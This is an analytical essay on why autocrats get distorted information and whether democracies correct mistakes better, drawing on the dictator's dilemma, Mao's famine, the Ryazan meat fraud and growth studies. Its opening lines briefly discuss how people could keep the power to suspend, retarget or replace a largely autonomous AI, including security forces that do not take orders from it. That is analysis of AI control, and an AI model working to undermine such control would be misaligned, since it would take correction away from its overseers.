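People could still leave most decisions to the AI while keeping the right to suspend it, change its goals or replace it at fixed intervals. To use that right, they would need people who could run essential services during the change, and security forces that didn't take orders from the AI.

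## What rulers are told in autocracies

A government can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about, and autocrats have particular trouble learning about theirs. Officials whose careers depend on the ruler gain by pleasing him or her, and honesty becomes dangerous if the ruler also punishes people for bringing bad news. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma, in which rulers learn less about the country the more they punish unwelcome news.

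Rulers often know that some of the praise they hear is false, but they can't tell which, because loyal and disloyal people offer the same praise. Wintrobe's *The Dictator's Dilemma* gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did and often entered musical contests. His audiences were afraid to boo, so he could learn very little from their applause about how well he played.

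In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He had drawn cheers in the same square in 1968, but this time people jeered. Video shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

### How much a cheering crowd reveals

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turn the problem into a model. A popular ruler always gets public support. An unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people hide their opinions. If the ruler was popular with probability p to begin with, the probability after a show of support is

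p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p, the prior probability that the ruler is popular, is 0.3. In a mild regime, where crowds cheer an unpopular ruler one time in ten, cheering raises that probability to 81 per cent. In a harsh regime, where they cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, cheering raises it only to 32 per cent.

A ruler who can't tell whether public support is sincere must either call out the security forces, perhaps for nothing, or leave them in barracks and perhaps lose power. Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues show that this isn't always true, because a repressive state can also mobilise its forces more easily. In their model, the most repressive rulers always mobilise and always survive. Moderately repressive rulers sometimes rely on apparent support and lose power, as Ceauşescu did. They can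 reduce the risk by holding partly free elections, since a victory may discourage opponents even if fraud contributed to it.

Being able to stay in power without knowing whether people are content may reassure a ruler, but it doesn't help the country, because the ruler then has less reason to find out whether people are hungry.

### Why frightened rulers choose weaker advisers

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain why a dictator might prefer not to hire a clever adviser who could find out the truth. In their model of "degenerate autocracy", a ruler is sometimes vulnerable to a challenge but can't tell when. He can take a precaution that would defeat the challenge, but it has drawbacks, so he wants to take it only when necessary and appoints an adviser to judge when that is. The adviser's competence θ is the probability of judging correctly. An adviser who sees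 danger can report it, or say that all is well and hope for a reward from the ruler's successor.

Let q now stand for the probability that the ruler is vulnerable, w for the adviser's wage and π for the punishment if the ruler survives and discovers the lie. The adviser lies if the successor's reward is greater than

w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

Suppose q is 0.3, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. After seeing signs of danger, an adviser with a competence of 0.9 is 79 per cent sure that the ruler is vulnerable, while one with a competence of 0.6 is only 39 per cent sure. The abler adviser would therefore betray the ruler for any reward above 2.3, but the weaker one would need more than 8.8. A competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better tell when betrayal would succeed.

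Repression makes this danger matter more. A ruler who kills a defeated rival is less likely to face a challenge soon, but gains a reputation for killing rivals. That reputation gives any successor a strong reason to kill the former ruler. As losing power becomes more dangerous, the ruler accepts worse advice in return for loyalty and so makes worse decisions, even though killing the rival and favoring loyalty were each rational at the time.

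Wintrobe's subjects keep quiet out of fear, whereas Egorov and Sonin's adviser lies out of ambition. Harsher punishment makes the adviser more honest because the ruler in their model punishes only proven lies. Real rulers often punish accurate bad news as well, which gives even a loyal adviser a reason to lie.

Egorov and Sonin apply the model to Vladimir Putin, who has given high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards and who, before invading Ukraine in 2022, ignored expert advice that didn't support the war. In their view, a ruler who picks weak advisers to guard against betrayal also gets bad advice on matters where betrayal isn't an issue. They don't suggest that traitors misled Putin.

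This plausibly explains how a blunder can happen, but Egorov and Sonin chose these famous cases for their bad outcomes, so the list can't show how often blunders happen. The decline isn't inevitable. Francisco Franco brought competent reformers into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, though only after repression had fallen sharply. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model in which the adviser himself may seize power. A very able ruler can then risk having an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey, but such partnerships are rare. Term limits may also interrupt the cycle. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says that China's practice of changing presidents every ten years was "basically resetting the clock", and that removing the limit under Xi Jinping may end this.

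### A harvest that didn't exist

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, after promising that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Officials soon learned which reports he wanted. He made senior colleagues who urged caution confess their mistakes, the party leader of Henan province lost his post, and an enthusiastic supporter joined the Politburo. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how provinces then competed to report higher yields. On 12 July, Fujian claimed a record rice yield of 3,275 jin per mu (Chinese units of weight and area). By 5 September, Guangdong was claiming 60,437, more than eighteen times as much.

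Leaders in Beijing knew that local officials exaggerated. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for this and told Mao to expect a harvest of 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. In December, according to *The Great Famine*, the party's Central Committee reported the lower figure. The true harvest was about 200 million tonnes.

Beijing could not have corrected the reports by applying the same discount to all of them, because the provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. If Beijing had halved every figure, Shandong's would still have been about twice the true harvest, while Jilin's would have been more than 40 per cent too low.

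China's government believed it had too much grain, so it cut the area sown with grain by about 10 per cent in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 per cent that year, but the state took more grain from the villages and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. The famine then under way killed between 16 and 30 million people.

Beijing had also lost the means to check what it was told. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices couldn't reveal a shortage, and it controlled the newspapers. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them. When a few local officials reported shortages in 1959, the central government told them to find their own solutions. Some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had worsened.

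The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reporting at a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, and Mao purged him. Mao received a frank report on mass starvation only in October 1960. By the beginning of 1961, a little over two years after the false harvest estimate, the government had reversed the policies and was importing grain, according to the London Review of Books' review of *Tombstone*, a history of the famine.

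Historians disagree about how much of this delay was due to ignorance. Fan and colleagues compare Beijing's decisions about how much grain to move out of each province with provincial officials' decisions about how much to sell back to the villages. By 1959, provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse, so they evidently knew about it. Beijing's transfers didn't favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This fits the view that the central government didn't know, but it might have acted the same way if it had known and had other priorities.

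The historian Frank Dikötter takes that second view in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*. He writes that Mao received many reports of the horror, and in March 1959 ordered the party to take up to a third of all the grain. Thomas Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had already learned. In late 1958 Mao had condemned practices that were starving peasants and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause, but after Lushan he began an even harsher campaign against doubters.

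Bernstein's evidence makes it hard to present Mao simply as a victim of his subordinates. False figures can explain why Beijing thought it had grain to export, but not why Mao frightened officials again when he knew what fear did to them. His ignorance was partly his own doing, and better reports would have saved lives only if he had been willing to act on them.

### Three years' meat in one

The Soviet case is smaller and better documented. Ryazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow, planned to deliver about 50,000 tonnes of meat to the state in 1959. In December 1958 its party conference promised 75,000. Three days later an aide to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev arrived and asked for 150,000, to help the country catch up with the United States. The regional party chief, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. On 16 December 1959 the region announced that it had met this target, and national newspapers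 celebrated on their front pages.

Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, uses party archives to show where the meat came from:

| Source | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Genuine deliveries | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow's shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted but kept on farms to fatten, some counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat sold back to farms and delivered again, with false receipts | 16,800 |

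The purchases were legal but added nothing to the country's food supply, and the campaign left Ryazan's collective farms with almost 350 million roubles of debt. Larionov still promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960.

Moscow did receive warnings. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev that the papers were in order but the meat was missing. Within five weeks, the district's party secretary had called a meeting where 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the party. The secretary also helped collect more than 60 signatures on a denial, and Evtiukhin backed down. Sixty signatures are hardly better evidence than one if one boss can make everyone sign, but a senior official in Moscow later said of a similar denial from another district, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?"

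Larionov killed himself in September 1960, nine months after the announcement and on the eve of his dismissal. A formal inquiry followed in Moscow in December. Officials traced the cheating back to false milk figures in the mid-1950s, so it had gone on for five or six years. The official account still maintained that Ryazan had delivered 100,000 tonnes honestly, which at least one member of the ruling Presidium knew to be false.

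Fear helps explain why officials accepted an impossible target. When Larionov asked district secretaries one by one whether they would meet it, nobody asked how. But Gorlizki argues that fear alone can't explain why hundreds of people risked forging receipts. The worst fraud was in districts whose leaders had known Larionov for years and owed him their careers. He protected them, and boasted that he had not reprimanded a single party official in five years. In Kirov, a similar region with an equally overbearing party chief, officials had weaker personal ties and cheated much less.

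Two regions can't establish a general rule, but the comparison adds to Wintrobe's account by suggesting that people who trust each other may mislead a ruler, as well as people who fear him. Replacing a cruel regional boss with a kinder one wouldn't necessarily have produced honest figures.

### Policy trials in China after Mao

China after Mao offers the best evidence that an autocracy can find out what works. Since the 1980s the central government has tried out most major reforms in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied four decades of these trials. For the working-paper version, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980. They then traced where each trial took place and whether the policy spread.

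About 46 per cent of the policies never went national. The government tried one reform of county finances in 1,246 counties over more than a decade, then ended the trial in 2015 without extending it nationwide. So the trials were more than a formality. In The Economist's *China has a celebrated history of policy experiments* (2022), Wang calls the method a "huge improvement" on adopting every policy untested. The trials support Daniel A. Bell's claim that a hierarchy can experiment too.

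But the trials gave the central government a flattering picture. China's planning agency wants test sites to be representative, but in 81 per cent of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. In about half of the experiments, the difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to officials' incentives. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion had more reason to take part, and ministers' political connections influenced their choice of sites. The Economist reports that taking part in a successful experiment made a local official 22 per cent more likely to be promoted.

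Local governments also spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, and that extra spending disappeared when the policy went national. So a training scheme might succeed in a rich city with a generous budget and an ambitious mayor, then achieve little in a poor inland county.

The central government didn't fully allow for all this when it judged the results. It was more likely to adopt policies that it had tried in richer places. It was also more likely to adopt a policy if the test sites happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, even though the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. After national adoption, the places most like the test sites gained the most.

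We therefore know from the 46 per cent figure that the government rejected many policies, but not whether it rejected the right ones. Still, these biases are far milder than those of the Great Leap. They come from favourable sites and extra effort, and a government that knew about them could largely correct them by choosing sites at random and giving them fixed budgets.

Politics may be making the trials less useful. Ministries started 76 experiments in 2013, but only about half as many a year by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local offices. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, quoted in The Economist, says that under Xi experimentation has become "forced and feigned" because local officials fear making ideological mistakes. Local officials could experiment only while the centre allowed it, and *Laboratories of Autocracy*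 (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) finds that tighter central control since 2013 has reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

### Bad information in democracies

Democratic governments receive distorted information too. Lobbyists supply facts that suit their clients, and American tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Partisan media let voters avoid news that reflects badly on their own side. Governments also have a reason to delay bad news until after an election. In the spring of 2009 the Greek government forecast a budget deficit of 3.7 per cent of national income, and the government elected that October raised the figure to about 12.5 per cent.

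Democracies can also punish people who bring bad news. A Greek court convicted the country's chief statistician, Andreas Georgiou, of breach of duty for not seeking his board's approval of a higher deficit figure, even though the European Union's statistics office had accepted the figure. Subordinates can also keep quiet when their boss is not a dictator. Fan and colleagues give the example of the American bank Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive dismissed two dissenting risk managers shortly before it collapsed in 2008. Junior staff in a government department may also want to please its head.

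Policy trials can mislead democratic governments as well. Wang and Yang cite research on "nudge units", which test small changes such as a reworded letter. That research found that the effects shrank once officials applied the changes more widely. But they also cite a study of American states that found little tendency for richer states to lead in adopting new policies.

The main difference in a democracy is that some people whose careers don't depend on the government can contradict it, and some of them gain by doing so. When Moscow investigated Evtiukhin's letter, its investigators turned to the district secretary he had accused. In a democracy, he could have gone to a newspaper or an opposition party. They might have exaggerated the scandal, but the government's supporters would have played it down, and a reader could have compared the two accounts. Comparing provinces' harvest figures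 under Mao would have helped less, because they were all wrong in the same direction.

This protection fails when the rivals want the same thing. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, most Democratic senators joined the Republicans in authorising the use of force. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States, a functioning democracy, dramatically underestimated the cost of the war. In October 2004, about eighteen months after the invasion, the government's own inspectors publicly reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. But voters re-elected President George W. Bush, who had started the war, the next month.

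The remaining contrast is an argument for independent sources of information, which isn't quite the same as an argument for elections, because an autocrat could also allow a free press and an honest statistics office. But Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who relies on other people's information is in effect sharing power with them. A secure ruler may accept that, while a threatened one has a reason to close the newspapers when accurate reports would be most useful. An opposition that can win office has its own reason to keep newspapers open.

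## Growth, crises and famines in democracies and autocracies

If voters can remove bad governments, democracies should have fewer and shorter disasters than autocracies. They needn't have the fastest-growing economies, because a ruler whom nobody can stop may happen to choose an excellent policy. If democracies avoid disasters only because courts, parliaments and interest groups block every large change, they should also have fewer booms, but if they do it by spotting and reversing bad policies, they should keep most of the booms.

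### Average growth

Economists have mostly studied the broader question of whether democracies grow faster on average. Democracies are richer. In the data used in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in nondemocracies. But countries may become democratic because they are rich, or something in their history may have made them both rich and democratic. Countries also tend to democratise just after a recession, so an ordinary recovery can look like a benefit of democracy.

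Acemoglu and colleagues tried to deal with these problems using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Their index records 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. Their main model is

y(c,t) = βD(c,t) + γ₁y(c,t−1) + … + γ₄y(c,t−4) + α(c) + δ(t) + ε(c,t)

Here y is the logarithm of income per person in country c and year t, and D is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 otherwise. α accounts for permanent features of a country, such as its geography, and δ for anything that affects all countries equally in a given year. The equation includes income in the previous four years to account for the recession before a transition. ε covers everything else.

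The estimated effect in the first year, β, is 0.787 per cent. Most of a gain in one year carries over to the next, so the effects build up to β/(1 − Σγ) in the long run. The four γs add up to 0.963, so the long-run effect is 0.787/0.037, or about 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 35 per cent.

Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with other methods. Countries often democratise in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s, so a wave among its neighbours can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. Using these waves, they estimate a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years. Even a 20 per cent gain over 25 years is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which other differences between countries can easily hide.

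Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, question the assumption that worldwide trends, such as new technology, raise incomes everywhere by the same proportion. When they reanalysed the data for the 148 countries with long enough records, the original method still gave a long-run gain of about 21 per cent, but methods that let countries respond differently to worldwide trends gave between 4 and 6 per cent, with margins of error that include zero. The estimated first-year effect didn't shrink, and in one version it rose to 0.947 per cent. But incomes in that version returned to their usual path much faster, so the long-run effect was only 5.8 per cent (0.947/0.164).

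Other reanalyses support a larger effect. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrected the original estimates for a known statistical bias and found a substantially larger long-run gain. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024), in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, also let countries follow different trends and estimate that becoming a liberal democracy eventually adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. Democracy Without Borders reports a 2025 estimate by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that incomes are 8.8 per cent higher 20 years after a large increase in political freedom. By contrast, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that democracies have grown more slowly since 2000 because of their political systems.

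Researchers still disagreed in 2026, and *Business case for democracy* (Knutsen, 2026) notes recent studies on both sides. Taken together, research published since 2000 suggests a small positive association between democracy and growth that varies greatly from place to place. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than a large one, and little evidence supports the idea that autocracies grow faster on average.

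Comparing only democracies and autocracies may also hide the lower incomes of hybrid regimes, which mix features of both. In *The Political U*, Campos (2026) finds that hybrid regimes had incomes about 20 per cent lower than either full democracies or full autocracies. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2022) had attributed most of this gap to political instability. If so, some of the apparent benefit of democracy may come from leaving an unstable hybrid regime, and an autocracy that democratises only partly may lose income.

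### Collapses and booms

Growth rates in democracies and autocracies differ more clearly in their spread than in their averages. The table below counts each country once per decade from 1990 to 2009 and shows its average growth in income per person.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of country-decades | 154 | 145 |
| Income shrank | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Income grew by more than 10% a year | 0.6% | 5.5% |
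| Variance of growth rates | 5.5 | 23.1 |

The collapse of the Soviet economy makes these two decades unusual, but autocracies' growth also varied more than democracies' in most earlier periods since 1800. The exception was 1900–1939, when war and the Great Depression hit several democracies.

A regression covering 163 countries and more than two centuries gives a similar result after allowing for countries' initial incomes and the permanent differences between them. In a country as democratic as Uruguay was in 2019, income is 8.5 percentage points less likely to shrink in a given year than in one as undemocratic as Venezuela was that year, and 4.8 points less likely to shrink by more than 5 per cent. These differences are large relative to the average chances of 28.6 and 8.8 per cent. Volatility falls mostly in the upper half of the democracy scale, so a few democratic reforms may not make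 a very autocratic country's economy any steadier.

Democracies in the table had fewer extreme booms as well as fewer collapses, which would fit the theory that they simply block large changes. Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2017), in *Democracy Versus Dictatorship?*, found a more lopsided pattern. (This is Kunal Sen, not Amartya Sen, who is known for work on famine.) They divided the histories of 125 countries between 1950 and 2010 into growth episodes and identified 314 sharp changes in growth. For each episode, they estimated how much higher or lower income was at the end than the country's earlier growth and world trends would have predicted.

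Democracies gained about as much as autocracies as a whole when growth sped up, and lost less when it slowed down. This is closer to what successful error correction would produce. However, autocracies in which a ruling party controlled policy and chose the leaders did better than democracies when growth sped up. Sen and colleagues suggest that a party can settle the succession and keep a dead leader's promises, so investors have more reason to trust it than to trust a general or a king.

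Eight of the ten largest growth accelerations began in party-run autocracies. Taiwan's lasted from 1962 to 1993 and ended with income per person at about 5.5 times the predicted level. (The paper reports a gain of 170 per cent, but its figure is a logarithm.) Nine of the ten largest slumps also began in autocracies. Party rule offered no clear protection, as Iraq's slump began under a ruling party in 1979 and Afghanistan's did in 1986.

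Sen and colleagues classify each episode by the government in power when it began, which weakens this comparison. Brazil's slump, one of the ten largest, began under military rule in 1980 and lasted until 2001, but civilians took over in 1985. Malawi's began in 1978 and also lasted until 2001, although the country held multiparty elections in 1994. The study is therefore stronger evidence for smaller collapses in democracies than for shorter ones.

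### When a leader dies by chance

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader can be misleading. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of these deaths had little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. They looked for unusually large changes in either direction, since a successor may be better or worse.

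Growth changed more than usual after autocrats died, but not detectably after democratic leaders died. China's first long acceleration in growth, for instance, began in 1977, the year after Mao died. Replacing an autocrat with a typically better or worse one changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This suggests that a country's fortunes depend more on its leader when fewer people can stop that leader, though a democracy that can restrain a leader like Mao may also restrain a very good one.

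In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) warns against using this evidence to justify strong leaders. Reexamining the leaders' deaths in Jones and Olken's data, he found that only about a third of a country's unusually high or low growth in the first five years continued into the next five. An effect of 1.5 percentage points would therefore shrink to about half a point over the next five years. By comparison, Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and similar successes grew 3 to 4 points faster than the world average for decades.

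Easterly also found that growth varied much more within an autocrat's time in office than between autocrats. In one sample, average growth under different autocrats had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. In a simulation where leaders had no effect, it was still 2.9 points, because an average over a few years depends heavily on luck. Leaders mattered more in another version of the analysis, so the size of their effect is uncertain, but a decade of good growth is clearly weak evidence of a good ruler.

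People who admire successful autocrats also tend to pick them out after seeing the results, which a country choosing autocracy can't do. In the 1990–2009 data, about eight of the nine fastest-growing cases were autocracies. But an autocracy chosen in advance had only about a 1 in 18 chance of growing that fast, and was five times as likely to shrink.

Easterly also doubts that autocracy makes growth more volatile. Autocracies are more likely to be poor, fight civil wars and depend on exports such as oil, all of which can make growth erratic. When he controlled for many of these differences, autocracy was no longer reliably linked to volatility. Other researchers still find a link after controlling for wars and natural resources. Some of these controls may also hide part of autocracy's effect, since a reckless ruler may start the war that wrecks the economy.

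### Famine and the free press

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Amartya Sen says that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. This is one of the best-known arguments for democracy. He doesn't claim that democracies have no hunger or that every dictatorship has famines.

Sen argues that democracies prevent famines because newspapers report the first deaths, which forces officials to notice a local shortage, and elections give politicians a reason to act on it. Rulers seldom starve in a famine, but those in a democracy can lose office over one. Governments can also usually afford to act. A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of the population, and Sen estimates that these people, being poor, normally earn only about 3 per cent of national income. Governments can replace much of the victims' lost income by paying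 them to build roads or dig wells.

India is Amartya Sen's main example. Around three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under a British administration that Indians couldn't vote out and that restricted news of the disaster. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. When crops failed in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed nearly five million people. China, by contrast, kept its Great Leap policies for years while millions starved and officials reported record harvests.

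Several cases test how much the qualifications in Sen's claim can exclude:

- Bangladesh held an election in 1973 and had a famine in 1974. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000, the official figure, to more than a million. The country became a one-party state only in January 1975, although its government was already restricting political freedom.
- Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed a very large number of people in the south. The government was fighting a civil war there, and the victims had little political influence.
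- Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, which had a parliament and a lively press, when about a million people died in the famine of the 1840s. But few Irish people could vote, and Sen regards their rulers as politically remote from them.
- In Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, elected governments failed to prevent deaths from hunger. People disagree about whether there were enough deaths to call these famines.

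The famines in Bangladesh and Sudan are hard to reconcile with the claim that elections are enough to prevent famine. Sen's defenders can reply that neither country was a functioning democracy, but they need evidence other than the famine itself, or no case could count against his claim. A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that famine is less likely where the people at risk can vote and journalists can reach them and publish what they find.

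Most democracies have been too rich to face famine, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a poor country with an unaccountable government has a 1 per cent chance of famine each year. Even if democracy made no difference, India would have had nearly an even chance of avoiding famine for 75 years. If poor democracies had together gone 300 country-years without famine, the chance of that happening by luck would be only about 5 per cent. The record of all poor democracies is therefore much stronger evidence than India's alone, but it depends on which countries a researcher includes.

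Elections have been less effective against ordinary hunger and disease than against famine. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, compares India's death rate of 12 per 1,000 people with China's rate of 7. Given India's population at the time, the difference came to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year, or about 31 million over eight years. That is slightly more than the book's figure for deaths in China's famine, an estimate of just under 30 million. Newspapers report famines but usually don't report a village child's death from diarrhoea, and voters are unlikely to dismiss a government over deaths they have come to regard as normal.

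### Infant health

Infant mortality is a useful measure because many infant deaths are cheap to prevent and it reflects the condition of the poor better than average income does. In the data collected by Acemoglu and colleagues, infant deaths averaged 77 per 1,000 births in non-democracies and 33 in democracies. Differences in wealth could account for most of this gap.

In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012), the economist Masayuki Kudamatsu used surveys from 28 countries to compare the survival of babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation. He accounted for general medical progress by also tracking births to mothers in countries that hadn't democratised. He found that democratisation after the Cold War reduced infant mortality by 1.2 percentage points, about 12 per cent of the average rate. Comparing siblings rules out many differences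 between families as explanations, but another reform introduced at the same time could still explain part of the fall.

Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting machines provides evidence about what happens when more people's votes count. The paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, and many people with little education made mistakes that invalidated their votes. The machines showed the candidate's photograph and guided voters through the process. In 1998 only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines, so the economist Thomas Fujiwara could compare places just above and below that cutoff. The machines prevented mistakes that would have invalidated about a tenth of all votes cast.

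V-Dem Institute's *The Case for Democracy* (2021) reports that public health spending rose by 34 per cent over eight years after Brazil introduced electronic voting machines. Fujiwara estimated the effects on spending and health by comparing states that adopted the machines at different times. Less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies, but he found no such improvement for more educated mothers. This supports Sen's point about incentives, since politicians spent more on poor people's health once more of their votes counted. It is weaker evidence about correcting mistakes, because politicians may already have known that health services were poor.

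### Doubtful figures and labels

Dictators can make their economies look better by publishing false figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez looks for signs of this by comparing official growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which usually increases as an economy grows. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and the difference was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. He concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent.

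At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 5 per cent a year would report growth of 6.75 per cent. After 20 years, the country's official income would be about 39 per cent too high. False figures therefore tend to hide any advantage democracies have in average growth. Some of the worst-run autocracies, such as North Korea, publish no usable figures, so many studies leave them out.

Exaggerated growth figures could also explain some of the extra volatility in autocracies, but not all of it. Multiplying every growth rate by 1.35 would increase the spread by 35 per cent, whereas in Easterly's data growth varied about twice as much from year to year within autocracies as within democracies. If autocracies hid recessions, official figures would understate the gap.

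Cause and effect are harder to separate. Including each country's past income in the model helps, but the effect of income on democracy may vary. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) finds that rising income makes poor countries less democratic and richer countries more democratic, which a model with a single average effect would not show.

A capable state is another possible explanation. Famine relief requires roads, records and officials who turn up for work, all of which also help an economy grow. Comparing a country with its own past controls for permanent differences in state capacity, but not for a civil service that improves while the country is becoming democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that many new democracies still suffer from corruption and weak administration.

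Results also depend on how researchers define democracy. On the widely used Polity index, which runs from −10 to 10, the United States scored 9 for most of the early nineteenth century, when it had slavery. Its score rose to 10 in 1871, although women couldn't vote nationally until 1920. Sen and colleagues treat countries above 0 as democracies, while Easterly uses a cutoff of 7.5. The cutoff matters because growth becomes noticeably steadier only among countries scoring 8 or more. Evidence from established democracies may therefore be a poor guide to a country that has just held its first election.

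### Where democracies have done badly

China is the most important case on the other side. Its growth accelerations from 1977 to 1990 and from 1991 to 2010 are both among the ten largest in the study by Sen and colleagues. Official figures probably exaggerate China's growth, but one estimate for 2008 to 2016, 1.7 percentage points a year below the published rate, is still nearly 7 per cent a year. China's leaders also corrected some major mistakes, including collective farming, without facing an election, and they tested many reforms locally first. But the same party had caused the famine, so its full record shows the wide spread of outcomes that the theory predicts for autocracy.

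Democracies have been slow to deal with problems whose costs come later. Elected governments knew about the dangers of climate change for decades while emissions kept rising. The people it will harm most are often too young to vote, not yet born or citizens of other countries, so they can't vote out the governments responsible. Governments are also tempted to borrow, because today's voters benefit from spending that later taxpayers will have to pay for. Japan's government debt is more than twice the country's annual output. Elections can also reverse good policies, or at least stop governments from sticking to any policy. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

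Autocrats could in theory plan further ahead than elected leaders, but many have spent heavily on their own security or kept their economies dependent on oil. Voters in democracies are better at correcting mistakes that hurt them soon and visibly than mistakes that hurt someone else later.

The Covid-19 pandemic offers mixed evidence on whether democracies or autocracies handle crises better. China's strict controls kept recorded deaths very low for almost three years, while the United States had more than a million. But New Zealand, a democracy, also kept the virus out, and reopened after vaccinating most of its people. China kept its controls long after other countries had dropped theirs. After protests, it abandoned them suddenly in December 2022, when many of its oldest citizens were still not fully vaccinated. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the following five weeks. Some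 outside estimates of deaths for the whole wave are well over a million.

Official COVID-19 death counts are too unreliable to rank governments. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported. Undercounting wasn't limited to autocracies. The estimate for India was about 4.7 million, roughly ten times the official figure, though the Indian government disputed the estimate. Better estimates also show large differences among democracies, so being able to remove a government didn't guarantee a good response to a fast-moving emergency.

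### Correction, incentives or property rights

A democracy can have a better record without being better at correcting mistakes. Its government may want to please more people from the start, or its courts may protect property and encourage investment. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt provide some evidence on these explanations by estimating the effects of different democratic institutions while controlling for the others. Freedom of expression, freedom of association and a legislature that can restrain the government had the strongest long-run links with growth. Clean elections had a moderate, steady effect. The effect of courts that restrain the government faded after about three decades, and the rule of law, which includes secure property, had no additional effect.

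The institutions with the strongest effects are also the ones people use to report and contest mistakes, which counts against the view that property rights explain everything. But free speech and free association also help businesses by spreading new ideas and technology. Countries often gain all these institutions at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

The estimates of average growth fit the incentives explanation at least as well as the error-correction one. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracies invest more and provide more schooling and health care, though these findings are less firm than their main result. A government might do all this to win votes without correcting any mistakes. The Brazilian voting machines are an even clearer case of incentives. The evidence on leaders' deaths shows that democratic leaders faced restraints, but not whether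 anyone reversed their mistakes.

The smaller economic collapses in democracies are better evidence for error correction, especially since democracies did about as well as autocracies overall when growth sped up. Famine prevention is the clearest example of how correction might work, with journalists reporting a shortage and politicians acting before it kills many people. But incentives also play a part, because the politicians act to stay in office.

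Nobody has yet shown directly that democracies correct the same kind of mistake faster than autocracies. A direct test would compare similar policy failures in both, such as price controls that emptied the shops, and measure how long each government took to admit the problem and change course. It would need to include failures that governments hid, because otherwise the autocracies that concealed their mistakes best would appear to have made the fewest.

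## Whether a loyal AI adviser would cure a ruler's ignorance

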